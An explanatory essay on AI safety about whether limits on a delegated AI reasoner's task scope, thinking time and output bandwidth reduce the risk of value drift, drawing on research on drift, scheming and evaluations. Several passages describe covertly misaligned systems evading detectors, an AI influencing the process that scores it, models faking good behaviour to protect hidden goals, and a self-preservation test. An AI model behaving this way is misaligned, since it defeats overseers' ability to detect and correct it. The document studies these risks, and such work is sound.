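# How Task Scope, Thinking Time and Output Width Change the Risk of Delegated Deliberation

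## What is delegated deliberation, and what are the three limits?

Delegated deliberation means giving another reasoner a question that needs judgement and acting on its conclusion. Patients do this with doctors, and governments do it with commissions of inquiry. In AI safety research, the reasoner is usually an AI system, a computer simulation of a person, or a large group of copies of either, which could think for much longer than a commission and mostly unobserved. The *delegated reasoner* is whoever or whatever does the thinking, and the *principal* is the person or body that hands over the question and uses the answer.

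A reasoner that thinks for long enough may undergo *value change*, meaning that it comes to aim at different things from those it aimed at when it started. The principal may then act on an answer that serves aims the principal would have rejected. Limiting the reasoner's task scope, thinking time and output bandwidth might keep this risk small. *Task scope* covers the questions the reasoner may work on, the methods it may use and the outcomes that earn it reward. *Thinking time* is the amount of sequential reasoning it does. *Output bandwidth* is the amount of information its answer can carry. Each limit also makes the reasoner less useful, because people mostly want to delegate broad questions that take a long time to think through and need a full answer.

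### Two cases

The purest case of delegated deliberation is in alignment researcher Paul Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). Indirect normativity, philosopher Nick Bostrom's term, means specifying an AI's values by describing how to identify them instead of writing them down. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* gives the usual example of an AI that should value whatever a rational agent would value under idealised conditions.

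Christiano made the pointing precise by first defining a particular person mathematically, for instance as the simplest model that fits the person's observed responses. He then imagined placing that simulated person in a hypothetical environment with enormous computing power and letting them think until their views settled. Their final output defines what the AI is to pursue. The AI doesn't have to run the simulation, only to reason about what it would output, as a mathematician can know that a program will print an even number without running it.

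The appeal of delegated deliberation is that people facing a possible catastrophe can work on surviving it and leave moral philosophy to someone with more time. Christiano thought it was the first exact goal he knew of that "does not obviously lead to terrible consequences" when an AI pursues it without restriction, though he did not think it was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

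In later discussion, the proposal's author listed two drawbacks. An AI able to acquire power might still be unable to reason about such an abstract definition. The definition also depends on the decisions of hypothetical people very unlike any who exist. He considered the second drawback more minor, but it is the major one for value change. The person who announces the result has been through a period of thought that no human has ever been through, and the proposal works only if that person still cares about roughly the right things.

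The other case is closer to practice. In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a February 2026 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt considers developers who hand much of the safety problem to AI systems. He uses "deferring" to mean letting the systems do virtually all the work of building more capable and better aligned successors, handling dangers from other AI projects, and making strategic decisions. Humans would keep the long-run choices that depend on values, such as how to govern the Earth, and the systems would have to accept correction and shutdown. A developer could also defer only in some domains, or task by task, and Greenblatt expects task-by-task deference to matter well before full deference.

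Greenblatt mostly sets aside *scheming*, where an AI system secretly works against its developers. He focuses on whether the systems would have the skill and judgement for work that humans cannot easily check, and whether they would really apply themselves to it. Value change is one worry among several. He wants the systems to stay aligned through the equivalent of decades of work, and he names alignment that drifts over time as a danger, but he leaves aside how to prevent drift that ends in scheming or a grab for power. *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* raises a similar concern. It places the handover at the point where AI agents do most of a company's internal software research and human oversight has little effect on safety. One of its arguments for trusting the agents is that they are approximately aligned when they begin and stay that way until they finish the task. Testing before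 the handover bears on the first claim, but the second needs a reason to expect that the work itself will not change them.

The two cases differ greatly. Christiano's reasoner is hypothetical, thinks without a time limit and gives a single output, whereas Greenblatt's reasoners are real machines that act continually and that people could in principle still stop.

### From changed values to a changed world

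For example, a foundation has money for one of 32 proposed medical research programmes. It gives the proposals to a delegated reasoner, which studies them and returns a number from 1 to 32. The foundation then funds the programme with that number.

A change in a reasoner's values causes harm only if it changes the answer and that answer then changes what happens. Suppose a reasoner starts by ranking medical programmes by their benefit to patients but ends by ranking them by how much they would enlarge the role of AI in medicine. If programme 19 then comes out on top instead of programme 7, the money goes to 19, and the patients whom 7 would have helped go without. If programme 7 is best on both rankings, the reasoner still returns 7 and does no harm, however much its values have changed.

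As a formula, the expected harm is

*P*(unendorsed change) × *P*(different answer, given the change) × average harm of the different answer.

In a made-up example, the chance of a bad change to the reasoner is one in ten. A reasoner changed in this way picks the wrong programme half the time, and the wrong programme wastes $4 million on average. The expected loss is then 0.1 × 0.5 × $4 million, or $200,000.

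Thinking time acts on the first factor. If change comes gradually with reflection, or by accident at some rate per hour of thought, then less thought means less change. Output bandwidth acts only on the later factors, which are how far the answer can go wrong and what it can do. Even a reasoner that has become a fanatic can return only one of 32 answers. Task scope may act on both the first factor and the later ones. A narrow question may give the reasoner fewer occasions to reconsider what it cares about, and a reasoner that can only read proposals and return a number has fewer means of doing damage. The effect on the first factor is uncertain because a reasoner can still think broadly about a narrow question.

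The formula leaves out other causes of bad answers. A reasoner with perfectly stable values can still make mistakes, and it will probably make more of them if the foundation gives it ten minutes instead of a month. A reasoner may also have had bad values from the start. A cap on thinking time does little about that, but a cap on output works the same way wherever the bad values came from.

### Which changes count as harm

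The first factor is limited to "unendorsed" value change because some value change is welcome. An *endorsed change* is one that the principal would accept after understanding how it came about. Suppose the reasoner starts out ignoring the pain that a treatment causes, reads patients' accounts of it, and from then on gives pain some weight. The foundation might well decide that it should have asked for this. It would object if the reasoner instead lost its concern for patients because it kept recalling a clever phrase in proposal 19. A change of belief is different from a change of values. If the reasoner drops programme 7 after discovering a flaw in its statistics, it has learned something about the programme, but its values haven't changed.

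The test for whether a change in values is endorsed has to lie with the principal, not with the AI system that changed. The Redwood Research essay calls for AI systems that endorse their own preferences on reflection, meaning that a system with a good understanding of its situation and plenty of time to examine itself would keep its core properties. This is a useful test of stability at the start, but it is much weaker after a change, because a reasoner that has come to value something new will usually approve of valuing it. Even the principal's endorsement is an imprecise test. Joe Carlsmith, in *On the limits of idealized values*, finds circularity and indeterminacy in the idea that what someone would value under ideal conditions can serve as an authoritative standard.

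### Thinking time and clock time

Thinking time is the amount of sequential reasoning done, measured from the reasoner's point of view rather than by the clock. If faster hardware runs a simulated person at fifty times human speed, a week on the clock is almost a year of thought, so a one-week limit would mainly restrict how long the foundation waits. In the Redwood Research scenario, systems running for months at that speed go through perhaps a decade or two of human-equivalent time.

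Parallel copies can do a lot of work in total without any one of them thinking for long. *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* describes hypothetical AI agents that complete 10,000 four-hour research tasks every 24 hours. That is 40,000 hours of work, or roughly twenty working years for one person. If the tasks are independent, no line of thought runs for longer than four hours. But if each task starts from the conclusions of the one before, the line of thought grows with every handover, and so does the opportunity for a small shift in values to be passed along. For a group of agents, the relevant quantity is therefore the longest chain of steps in which each depends on the last.

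A cap on thinking time puts some questions out of reach, however much computing power the principal uses to run extra copies. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that some problems are inherently serial, among them mathematical reasoning, physical simulation and sequential decision-making. Each step needs the result of the step before it, so extra workers have nothing to start on. A commenter on the proposal to pass the buck made the same point about people, saying that in general a crowd of copies with three months each cannot do what one copy could do in six.

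The natural unit of thinking time for a language model is the *token*, a piece of text, often a word or part of one, that the model produces at each step. According to *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), the architectures that scale best cannot freely add sequential steps within a single pass through the network when a problem is hard. But the model can write out its reasoning to any length and read it back, so the length of the written reasoning is a fair first measure of thinking time.

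It is also an overestimate, because some steps in such traces could have run side by side. *Parason* (2026) examined these parallelisable steps. Some establish separate facts that the model needs later, while others try out uncertain ideas and backtrack when they fail. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, these trials made up more than half of the parallelisable steps for every model in the comparison. A trace of 50,000 tokens may therefore contain a much shorter chain of dependent thought. But a limit on value change should not ignore the side branches. In *Parason*'s scheme, all branches, including the failed ones, go back into the reasoning history when they merge, so they can still influence everything that follows.

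### Task scope and episodes

The foundation can set the scope of its question tightly or loosely. In the tight version, the reasoner reads 32 proposals, has no internet access, cannot write to the applicants, and is rewarded for how highly expert reviewers rate its assessment. In the loose version, the foundation asks it to improve medical research and rewards it for results ten years later. The loose version gives it a stake in everything that happens in those ten years, including who runs the foundation.

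A common way to narrow the scope is to divide the work into bounded runs of the reasoner, called *episodes*. At the end of each episode, the principal stops the reasoner and settles its reward. If the reasoner's only goal is reward within the episode, it gains nothing by influencing what happens afterward. Episodes also limit thinking time, but only if nothing carries over from one to the next. A reasoner that leaves itself notes, for example, can in effect continue the same thinking in the next episode.

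The jobs that people most want to delegate may not fit within these limits. In the Redwood Research essay, developers give AI systems a mandate as broad as working out how humans can keep control of the future, and then doing it. Greenblatt does not expect short-sightedness within a task to help much with a mandate that broad. He leaves open whether the project could be assembled from many short-sighted parts, though this would be less efficient and would bring failures like those of large bureaucracies.

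### Five bits

Information is measured in bits, and *k* bits can distinguish 2^*k* possible answers. The foundation's reasoner chooses among 32 (2^5) answers, so its choice carries at most five bits. That limit holds only if the foundation reads nothing else from the reasoner. A one-kilobyte covering letter, which is less than a page, could carry as many as 8,000 more bits and would let the reasoner argue, flatter or mislead.

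A five-bit answer is probably safe for the foundation, though this depends more on how the answer is used than on its length. The foundation wrote the list of 32 programmes and uses the answer only to choose which one to fund, so the worst the reasoner can do is pick the worst programme on the list. If the list includes a plan to make a virus more contagious, even a five-bit answer could do great harm.

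If the 32 options are instead complete goals for an AI system powerful enough to reshape the world, the answer is still the same length, but its effect has no limit. Christiano's proposal has this form. The hypothetical process doesn't have to spell out a goal. It can return a single number, which the AI acts to maximize. The number can depend on what the AI does because the people in the simulation have vast computing power, so they can eventually work out how the AI would behave and score it accordingly. A bit count therefore measures how many answers the reasoner can choose between, but not what the recipient will do with the chosen answer.

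This arrangement drew an objection almost at once. If the number depends on what the simulated person concludes, and the AI aims for a high number, the AI has an incentive to influence the person to output a definition of the good that is easy to satisfy. It can do this without communicating with the person. If the person tries to predict the AI, the AI's dispositions affect what the person finds, and an AI that understands this can choose its dispositions to influence the verdict. The objector thought this was a strong argument against indirect normativity as a whole, whatever kind of output the person gives. In terms of the chain, the system that acts on the answer would be influencing the thinking that produces it.

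The reply was that the outer AI cannot control a program that does not respond to it. The simulation should take no input and deliver its result blind, and the people inside should avoid running a copy of the outer AI, as they would any other dangerous AI. This works only while they keep to it, and the same exchange suggested that they eventually would not. Once they understood enough theory, they might partly simulate the outer AI to see what it would do under various definitions. One participant held that letting the outer AI in at that stage is how the simulated people would come to control it. They would decide for themselves when that was safe, late in their deliberation, after their values had had the most time to change.

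## How can thinking change what a reasoner wants, and how fast?

A delegated reasoner's values might change because of a good argument, because of a bad one, or for no reason it could give. The cause matters to a principal who wants to limit thinking time, since some causes could have most of their effect in the first few hours and others might take years.

### How values change

The simplest case is deliberate revision, in which a reasoner finds that one of its values has consequences it cannot accept and gives the value up. Carlsmith's example is a person who tries to raise average welfare but would switch to total welfare if she saw more of what the average view implies. One implication is that a world where everyone's life is dreadful gets better when people with slightly less dreadful lives are added, because they raise the average. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal (2025), in *Will AI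 systems drift into misalignment?*, imagine the same thing happening to an AI system with long-term memory that sometimes thinks about moral philosophy and decides to revise its values.

A reasoner may also come to see its earlier values as examples or special cases of simpler and broader ones, which Ngo (2023) calls *value systematization*. His clearest human example is the utilitarian who starts with ordinary moral intuitions and ends up caring mainly about maximizing welfare, which covers many of them. The old values then last only as long as the new one supports them. A person who once valued honesty for its own sake may decide that it matters only as a means to welfare, and start lying whenever lying is useful. In an AI system, curiosity, a liking for new tools and a habit of stockpiling resources might merge into a desire for power over the world. But obedience and human morality might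 merge into doing what people would have wanted under ideal conditions, which many principals would welcome.

How far a reasoner systematizes its values depends on how it weighs simplicity against conservatism, Ngo's word for keeping the values one already has. People often systematize their morals but rarely their taste in food, and Ngo thinks AI systems may systematize much less than people do. A commenter asked why an agent would systematize at all, since one that cares about X, Y and Z and notices that W roughly generates all three can use W as a quick guide and still care about X, Y and Z. Ngo replied that the old values often don't settle what to do when they conflict, and that a capable mind will probably have ways to find and fix the parts of its thinking that don't make sense. If he is right, the hard moral questions that people most want to delegate are also especially likely to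 set off systematization, because they involve conflicts between values.

The same commenter also suggested that people drift toward broad values because they forget which of their goals were only means. An agent that loves only Alice and Bob might work to improve the whole economy for their sake. An ideal agent would always remember that reason, but people lose track of it. Similarly, the foundation's reasoner, choosing among 32 medical research programmes, might begin by using expected publications as a rough sign of benefit to patients, and after ten thousand comparisons simply prefer programmes that will publish more.

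A goal can also lose its meaning without anyone arguing against it. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers agents that replace the model of the world in which their goals are defined. One agent has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. When it adopts quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects, it's no longer obvious which states of the world count as success.

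De Blanc proposed a way to translate an agent's old goal into its new model of the world, and tested it on a very small example. An agent believes its corridor has four squares, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's method looks for a map φ from the new squares to the old ones that lets each model predict the other's movements and observations as closely as possible. The new utility function is *U*∘φ, where *U* is the old one, so each new square gets the value of the old square it maps to.

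A simple search program found a map that sends each end of the new corridor to the matching end of the old one, so the agent still goes to the right-hand end. But the middle of the five new squares maps to the old second and third squares with about equal probability. If the agent's goal had been to stand on the old third square, it would now head for the new fourth square and count the middle one as half a success, though nobody gave it this new goal. De Blanc called the method ad hoc. It applies only to a certain class of models and takes too much computation for large ones. An agent can avoid the problem by caring only about its own inputs, such as a reward signal, but then it has a reason to manipulate the signal.

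Some arguments change people's values without being good arguments. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or direct logical errors. An altruist who knows that the novel would change her this way has to decide whether the change would be insight or brainwashing. Afterward she will think it was insight. One possible test is whether the persuasion would have worked just as well for any other conclusion, as a fiery orator's might. But love of one's home town also fails this test, since people raised elsewhere love other places, and the test could miss harmful ideas that persuade because of their content. A reasoner that explores ideas for a century will probably meet more such harmful ideas than one that explores for a day. With many AI agents, one could also pass such an idea to the rest, a danger Clymer and colleagues mention.

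The remaining mechanism is random drift. The AI system in the 2025 scenario sometimes notices that its attitude to a topic such as democracy has changed, and it isn't sure why. A reader of the Redwood Research blog suggested how this might happen during training. Once a model consistently fakes good behaviour to protect a hidden goal, training responds only to whether the goal still makes it do so. Noise or a pressure toward simplicity can then alter the rest of the goal. Something similar might happen in a long deliberation to any value that is rarely relevant to the question.

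### When is a change an error?

A preference is easy to correct when it rests on a misread table, but difficult when the reasoner has made no factual or logical error and simply wants something else.

A common proposal is that a change in what someone wants is an error if an idealized version of that person, with full information and time to reflect, would reject it. Carlsmith doubts that there is only one such version. Human values are mixed up with beliefs, habits and feelings, and idealization is meant to make this jumble coherent, but there is no independent record of the right answer to check the result against. An imaginary robot that maximizes paperclips is different because its goal is stored separately, so one could make the robot cleverer and better informed and then check that the goal hadn't changed.

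Full information doesn't settle which values a reasoner should hold. A being that really had it would be very unlike a human, so Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being recommends a universe of tiny mirrored machines, organized around concepts he has no hope of understanding. He can't tell whether it has found something precious or gone badly wrong. The same facts, books and experiences in a different order might also produce an equally well-informed person with quite different values.

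Letting people choose their own method of idealization may not work, because their present opinions about methods could conflict with one another or be mistaken. Asking what they would choose after idealization is circular. It is also too easy a test, because anyone who could brainwash a person into maximizing paperclips could probably make them regard the brainwashing as enlightenment.

Carlsmith allows that the various procedures might converge, and that even if they don't, they may still agree about a lot. For example, he doubts that many of his possible idealized selves would devote themselves to eating bricks. He is also more willing to trust some of these selves than others. He would be inclined to listen to a version of himself that could go anywhere and see everything but was not much cleverer than he is. He becomes less confident when he imagines a whole civilization of such selves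 becoming steadily more alien.

A principal has a reason to prefer short deliberations even if longer ones are no more likely to go wrong. If a reasoner's values change over an afternoon, the principal can usually follow and judge the change. After a subjective century of change, there may be no fact about whether the reasoner went wrong, and the principal would have to decide whether to accept the new values without being able to understand them.

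### How the risk grows with time

Suppose that a reasoner has the same small chance of an unendorsed change in every hour of thought, however long it has already been thinking. This chance per hour is the *hazard rate*, *h*. The probability that a change has happened by time *T* is

1 − exp(−*hT*).

If *h* is 0.001 per hour, the probability is about 1% after 10 hours, 10% after 100 hours and 63% after 1,000. When *hT* is small, the probability is very close to *hT*, so halving the time halves the risk. A principal who will accept only a one-in-a-thousand chance has to stop this reasoner after an hour.

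A constant hazard also gives the reasoner a half-life, here 693 hours. A reasoner that has kept its values for 693 hours has an even chance of keeping them for another 693, so the principal can learn nothing about its future from its good record.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this model to AI agents' failures on tasks that take humans from minutes to hours. In data from the research organisation METR, a constant chance of failure for each minute of human working time fitted about as well as METR's more complicated curve. Ord's explanation was that a long task consists of many steps, and failing at any one ruins the attempt. Values could change in the same way if every hour of reading and thinking brings a similar chance of meeting a corrupting argument. But the data measure task failure, so they can't be used to estimate *h* for value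 change.

Other mechanisms may produce different patterns. The table uses invented figures to compare five mechanisms in a case where a principal stops a reasoner after 100 hours instead of 1,000.

| Pattern | How change grows with time *T*, in hours | Effect of stopping at 100 hours instead of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | Probability 1 − exp(−*T*/1,000) | Risk falls from 63% to 10% |
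| Steady drift | Distance in proportion to *T* | Distance falls to a tenth |
| Random walk | Typical distance in proportion to √*T* | Distance falls to about a third |
| Settling into a fixed state | Distance in proportion to 1 − exp(−*T*/20) | Distance falls by less than 1% |
| Falling hazard | Probability 1 − exp(−√(*T*/1,000)) | Risk falls from 63% to 27% |

Under steady drift, the reasoner's values move the same distance in the same direction every hour. The habit of treating publications as valuable in themselves might grow this way. If the principal can tolerate a small shift, the reasoner can think safely for some time before the shift becomes unacceptable. A time limit within that period removes the risk, provided the principal knows how fast the values drift.

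In a random walk, steps in different directions partly cancel out, so four times as much thinking only doubles the typical distance. A time limit therefore reduces the typical distance only modestly, but it reduces the risk of harm much more if small changes are harmless. Suppose the typical distance after *T* hours is √*T* units, distances follow a bell curve, and the principal objects only to shifts of more than 20 units. About a third of such reasoners would have shifted too far after 400 hours, compared with about 5% after 100 hours and fewer than one in ten thousand after 25 hours.

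Systematization could well settle, because once a few principles have absorbed all the other values, there is nothing left to absorb. In the table's example, the values have covered 95% of the distance to their end point after 60 hours, so a limit of 100 hours has almost no effect, and only a limit of a few hours would help. Where the reasoner settles then becomes the important question. Christiano's simulated person, who thinks until their views stop changing, reaches this end point by design.

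Under a falling hazard, the early hours are the most dangerous, so even a ten-hour limit leaves a risk of almost 10% in the example, compared with 1% under the constant hazard. There is some reason to take this pattern seriously, because Ord has changed his mind about AI agents. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), Ord concluded in 2026 that their hazard rates systematically decline as a task goes on.

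Zhao argues that the data can't show this, because a falling average hazard can come from a mixture of cases that each have a constant hazard. Suppose that half of all questions corrupt a reasoner at a rate of 0.01 per hour and the other half at 0.0001. The average hazard starts at about 0.005. After 500 hours, nearly all the reasoners with the higher-rate questions have changed, and the average among the unchanged reasoners is below 0.0002. That is about a thirtyfold fall, even though each reasoner's hazard stayed constant. Ord had made the same point in 2025 about human workers. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. A constant hazard would then predict about 0.4% success at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. People may recover better from their mistakes, or the figures may mix more and less able people.

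Repeated runs can help tell these explanations apart. If each question has its own constant hazard, two separate 100-hour runs on the same question are as likely to both end well as one 200-hour run is, whatever the mixture of questions. If the hazard falls during a run, the single long run is more likely to end well. This comparison assumes that the first half of a long task is as hard as the same work set as a short task. Zhao tested this assumption in four experiments on two open reasoning models. In each experiment, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the early steps that both versions shared. Longer lists in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the drop.

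For value change, the difference would affect whether a principal should replace a reasoner that has kept its values for 500 hours. If some questions are safer than others, a new copy could take over the same question at no extra risk. If the hazard declines over the course of each run, the new copy would have to go through the dangerous early hours itself.

### The Alignment Drift Hypothesis

So far the principal has only tracked how long the reasoner thinks. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal ask what happens when developers also look for AI systems whose values have changed, and correct or remove the ones they catch. Their *Alignment Drift Hypothesis* is that an AI system that starts out aligned will generally drift into misalignment after enough successive modifications, even if the modifications select for alignment using fixed and unreliable measures. Both training and the growth of long-term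 memory can modify a system, so the hypothesis covers a reasoner that thinks for months and remembers what it thought.

Alignment has been compared to the warmth of a pot in a cold room. A warm pot is a very particular arrangement of heat, and the random movement of molecules undoes it. Developers can maintain alignment by selecting for aligned behaviour. But if they rely on the same lie detector for a long time, the systems it misses make up a growing share of the population. This happens because the systems it catches go back for correction and may drift again, while the systems it misses stay as they are.

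Clymer and colleagues noticed that this argument is suspiciously general, because random change might just as well lead away from covert misalignment. Like alignment, covert misalignment is a very specific condition, since the system must have the wrong values and also pass every test. To make the argument work, they add that there are far more ways to be covertly misaligned than to be aligned, which is known as the *counting argument*.

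They spell this out in terms of a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The parameter combinations that make a model covertly misaligned must take up a much larger region than those that make it aligned. A path must also connect the two regions, and the model must keep scoring well in training along it, or training would push the model back. And a model must be likely to end up in the larger region after many training steps, wherever it started. They knew of no tests of these claims. They also give a reason to doubt the connecting path. A model may be unable to fool a lie detector without damaging the internal representations it uses for reasoning or writing code, and training would counteract that damage.

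To see how fast drift might go, they simulated 10,000 agents that all start out aligned. Each agent has its own probability of becoming misaligned at every step, and is either detectable or undetectable if it does. At each step some agents drift, the developers remove the detectable ones among them, and new aligned agents take their place. The new agents take their drift probability and detectability from values present in the surviving population.

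Alignment in this simulation falls only with the logarithm of the number of steps. If the population loses 5% of its aligned agents between steps 10 and 100, it loses about another 5% between steps 100 and 1,000. This happens because agents that drift quickly soon disappear. After 10 steps, most of the remaining agents take longer than 10 steps to drift, and after 20 steps most take longer than 20. The population therefore becomes steadier roughly in proportion to the time elapsed. How much alignment it loses depends on the agents that the developers start with. The losses soon level off if many of those agents drift very slowly, but if such agents are rare, undetectable misalignment has much longer to build up.

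If real populations behaved like this, shortening a long run would help little, since most of the drift would happen early. But the logarithm comes from replacing agents with steadier ones. A single reasoner that thinks alone for a decade doesn't go through this process, and neither do copies of it that all have the same tendency to drift.

The authors also simulated gradient descent, the usual training method, which adjusts a model's parameters a little at a time to reduce its errors. In the simulation, each correction pushes the system toward alignment but also makes the detector slightly less reliable. They compare this to hammering a nail into a box on a slippery floor, where every blow also pushes the box further away. Alignment eventually collapses unless the authors add a large enough penalty for evading the detector. The penalty represents the loss of ability that evasion might cause.

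The evidence from real systems is mixed. The authors cite *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, by Arike, Donoway and colleagues, which found drift in agents at work, and research in which harmless additional training weakened a model's safety training. But DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model whose developers did not train it to be honest or harmless, appears mostly benign in its written reasoning, although the hypothesis implies that it should be much more likely than other models to have coherent bad goals. The misaligned behaviour that the authors had seen elsewhere usually resembled characters from the training text or habits that training had directly rewarded, rather than goals that models had found by chance.

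In a small test, they took Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a Meta language model that rarely sought power illegally, and trained it further on Alpaca-GPT4, an ordinary set of instructions and answers that favors neither alignment nor misalignment. They then gave it invented emails in which obeying the law conflicted with preserving itself. In one, a company asks for technical arguments against a law requiring off-switches in advanced AI, and the model can answer honestly or exaggerate the dangers to protect its own freedom. The Llama model hardly changed. When they trained GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, its misalignment rose and then fell, which doesn't fit a steady drift. They could not explain the difference and called the results inconclusive. The test also doesn't show what long thinking does, because it changed the models through additional training.

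Clymer and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is probably false of current language-model agents. They guess that it is either inaccurate or describes a change too slow to matter, although they think it could still apply to more capable systems. A reader gave another reason for doubt. When further training damages a model's good behaviour, the reader expected the model to revert toward how it was before it learned to be an assistant. The model might then behave badly and incoherently, but it would not gain a new goal to pursue. A principal would at least notice this failure more easily than a reasoner that argues well for the wrong thing.

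### Workdays, decades and centuries

Economist Robin Hanson has considered much longer periods, for reasons largely unrelated to safety. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) forecasts an economy run by *ems*, computer emulations of particular human brains. He argues that brains, like other complex systems that adapt to their surroundings, become inflexible with experience, so that within a few subjective centuries an em can no longer compete with younger ones and has to retire. In an interview with MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, he gave a shorter figure, perhaps one subjective century. At the speed he considers typical, a thousand times that of a human, a century of thought takes about five weeks.

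In Hanson's forecast, much shorter-lived copies do most of the work. An em makes a copy of itself, called a "spur", at the start of the workday, and the spur ends or retires before the day is over. Many spur tasks take about an hour. Using spurs cuts costs by a factor of two or three, but the em that continues learns nothing from their work. Hanson's reasons are economic, but the result looks a lot like a strict limit on thinking time.

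Hanson's account of ageing is harder to apply to values. If inflexible minds are more likely to go wrong, the hazard rises with age and a time limit is especially useful. For example, if the hazard grows in proportion to the time already spent, halving a short deliberation cuts the risk to about a quarter. But an inflexible mind might hold on to its values more firmly, including those it ought to revise. Hanson also expects older ems to prefer peace to excitement, lie less and trust more, and a principal might endorse all of those changes.

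The general claim that adapting systems decay is also disputable. *Why Does Software Rot?* includes an objection from a programmer who still uses a Java programming interface from 1998 or earlier. Developers have updated it repeatedly, and the programmer finds it more flexible as a result. This shows that maintenance can keep an old system useful, though here people outside the system decided what to change.

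Greenblatt's guess about duration is much more optimistic. He thinks most of the difficulty lies in getting AI systems that can safely match top human experts for any reasonable period, such as a month, and that going from a month to a decade should be easier. His reason is that systems that can stay aligned through several years' worth of human labour could "bootstrap", using some of that time to improve their own alignment and so become safe for decades.

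Greenblatt's guess is hard to believe if the hazard is constant. A monthly risk of 1% adds up to a 70% risk over ten years. Keeping the ten-year risk down to 10% would require a monthly risk below 0.1%, which is much stricter than most people's idea of a safe month. The guess is therefore plausible only if the hazard is very low from the start or falls with time. Human experience gives it some support. One of the people who proposed the drift hypothesis has friends who have kept roughly the same values for over a decade. This evidence is limited, though, because those friends were not reconsidering the foundations of ethics at fifty times normal speed.

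Bootstrapping could make the hazard fall over time if the systems notice small changes early and repair them. Greenblatt also wants the systems to monitor one another, and developers to avoid kinds of drift that would affect all the systems at once or spread between them. In the Redwood Research essay, the systems have to be aligned enough at the start to make good decisions about improving their alignment. If they have already changed in a way they approve of, they may mistake the change for an improvement and build it into their successors.

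## Do language models' goals shift when they reason or act for longer?

No experiment has examined a language model's goals after a decade of reasoning. Existing experiments run from a few hundred tokens to a little over 20 million, and they record what models answer or do, which is only indirect evidence of their goals. In many of these experiments, models behave differently in longer runs, but the change often has little to do with a new goal.

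Suppose the foundation starts its reasoner from the same state 200 times, allowing an hour of thought in half of the runs and a month in the other half. If most of the hour-long runs pick programme 7 and most of the month-long runs pick 19, long thinking has pushed the choice in a consistent direction. If the month-long runs scatter over a dozen programmes, long thinking has made the choice more erratic without pushing it in any one direction. Alternatively, the reasoner may have favoured programmes like 19 from the start and given the conventional answer when it had little time. This would produce the same results as a consistent shift, but a time limit would only hide the existing preference until another question revealed it.

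### Thinking too long about easy questions

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which reasoning models do worse the longer they reason. In some experiments they controlled the length of reasoning, either with a prompt that gave a maximum number of tokens and a phrase ranging from "don't think" to "ultrathink", or with the low, medium and high settings of OpenAI's models. In others they let the models choose the length, collected five answers to each question and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones. Results are harder to interpret when the models choose, because a model may write more on a particular attempt when it is already confused.

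In the simplest task, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds up to five irrelevant bits of probability or computer code, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, was almost perfect without reasoning. As its reasoning grew longer, its accuracy fell to 85–90% with the mathematical distractions and to about 80% with the code. The accuracy of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open model, fell from 70% to 30% with five mathematical distractions when the prompt didn't set a reasoning length, but showed no such drop when it did. OpenAI's o3 stayed fairly steady on the mathematical version and improved on the code version when the prompt asked for more reasoning.

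The written reasoning gives some idea of what went wrong. The models noticed the distractions, considered the simple answer, and then went back to the distractions, apparently because they were trying to use everything in the prompt. They also mistook trivial questions for famous ones. When the models were told that a room of people has a 50.7% chance of containing two with the same birthday, and asked how many rooms there are, they recognised the birthday paradox and started on a complicated solution, although the answer is just one. Adding more distractions helped o3 here, probably because they made the paradox harder to recognise.

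In another task, closer to the foundation's problem, models had to predict students' grades from facts about their lives, such as study hours, sleep and stress. Study hours were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with the real grades. When Claude Opus 4 answered without reasoning, its predictions mostly followed study hours. With more reasoning, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions became less accurate. Sleep and stress are reasonable things to consider, so someone reading the reasoning might well have found it more thoughtful than the quick answer.

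The problem largely went away when the prompt included 8 or 16 other students with their real grades. The models then compared each new student with similar ones, and kept relying on study hours however long they reasoned. The foundation could likewise give its reasoner a set of old research programmes with known results. But it has no record of how much weight a patient's pain should get.

These are mistakes, not changes in the models' values. Still, they suggest that limiting thinking time for safety need not reduce accuracy, since a shorter limit would have improved accuracy on these questions. The effect is far from general, though. Gema and colleagues designed their tasks to produce it, and the same kind of models remained highly accurate on standard arithmetic tests when they reasoned for longer.

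### Consistent errors and scattered ones

The team also gave the models logic puzzles whose clues determine who lives where and does what. In the shortest attempts, the models mostly worked through the clues in order, while in the longest they tried one arrangement after another and kept doubting deductions they had already made. Attempts at the same puzzle could differ a lot, so it matters whether long reasoning leads to the same wrong answer each time or to different ones.

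Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this. They put the same question to the same model at least 30 times in most of their experiments, and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

*Bias* is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. *Variance* measures how widely the model's answers spread around that average. A model that reliably pursues the wrong goal has a large bias, and one that behaves erratically has a large variance. *Error-incoherence* is the share of total error that comes from variance. At 0, the model makes the same error every time, and at 1, its errors have no common direction.

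For example, the foundation might ask its reasoner how many patients a programme would help, when the true figure is 10,000. The reasoner is equally likely to give either of two answers, and the pair of answers depends on how long it thinks.

| Thinking time | Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 14 or 18 | 36 | 4 | 40 | 10% |
| Long | 8 or 16 | 4 | 16 | 20 | 80% |

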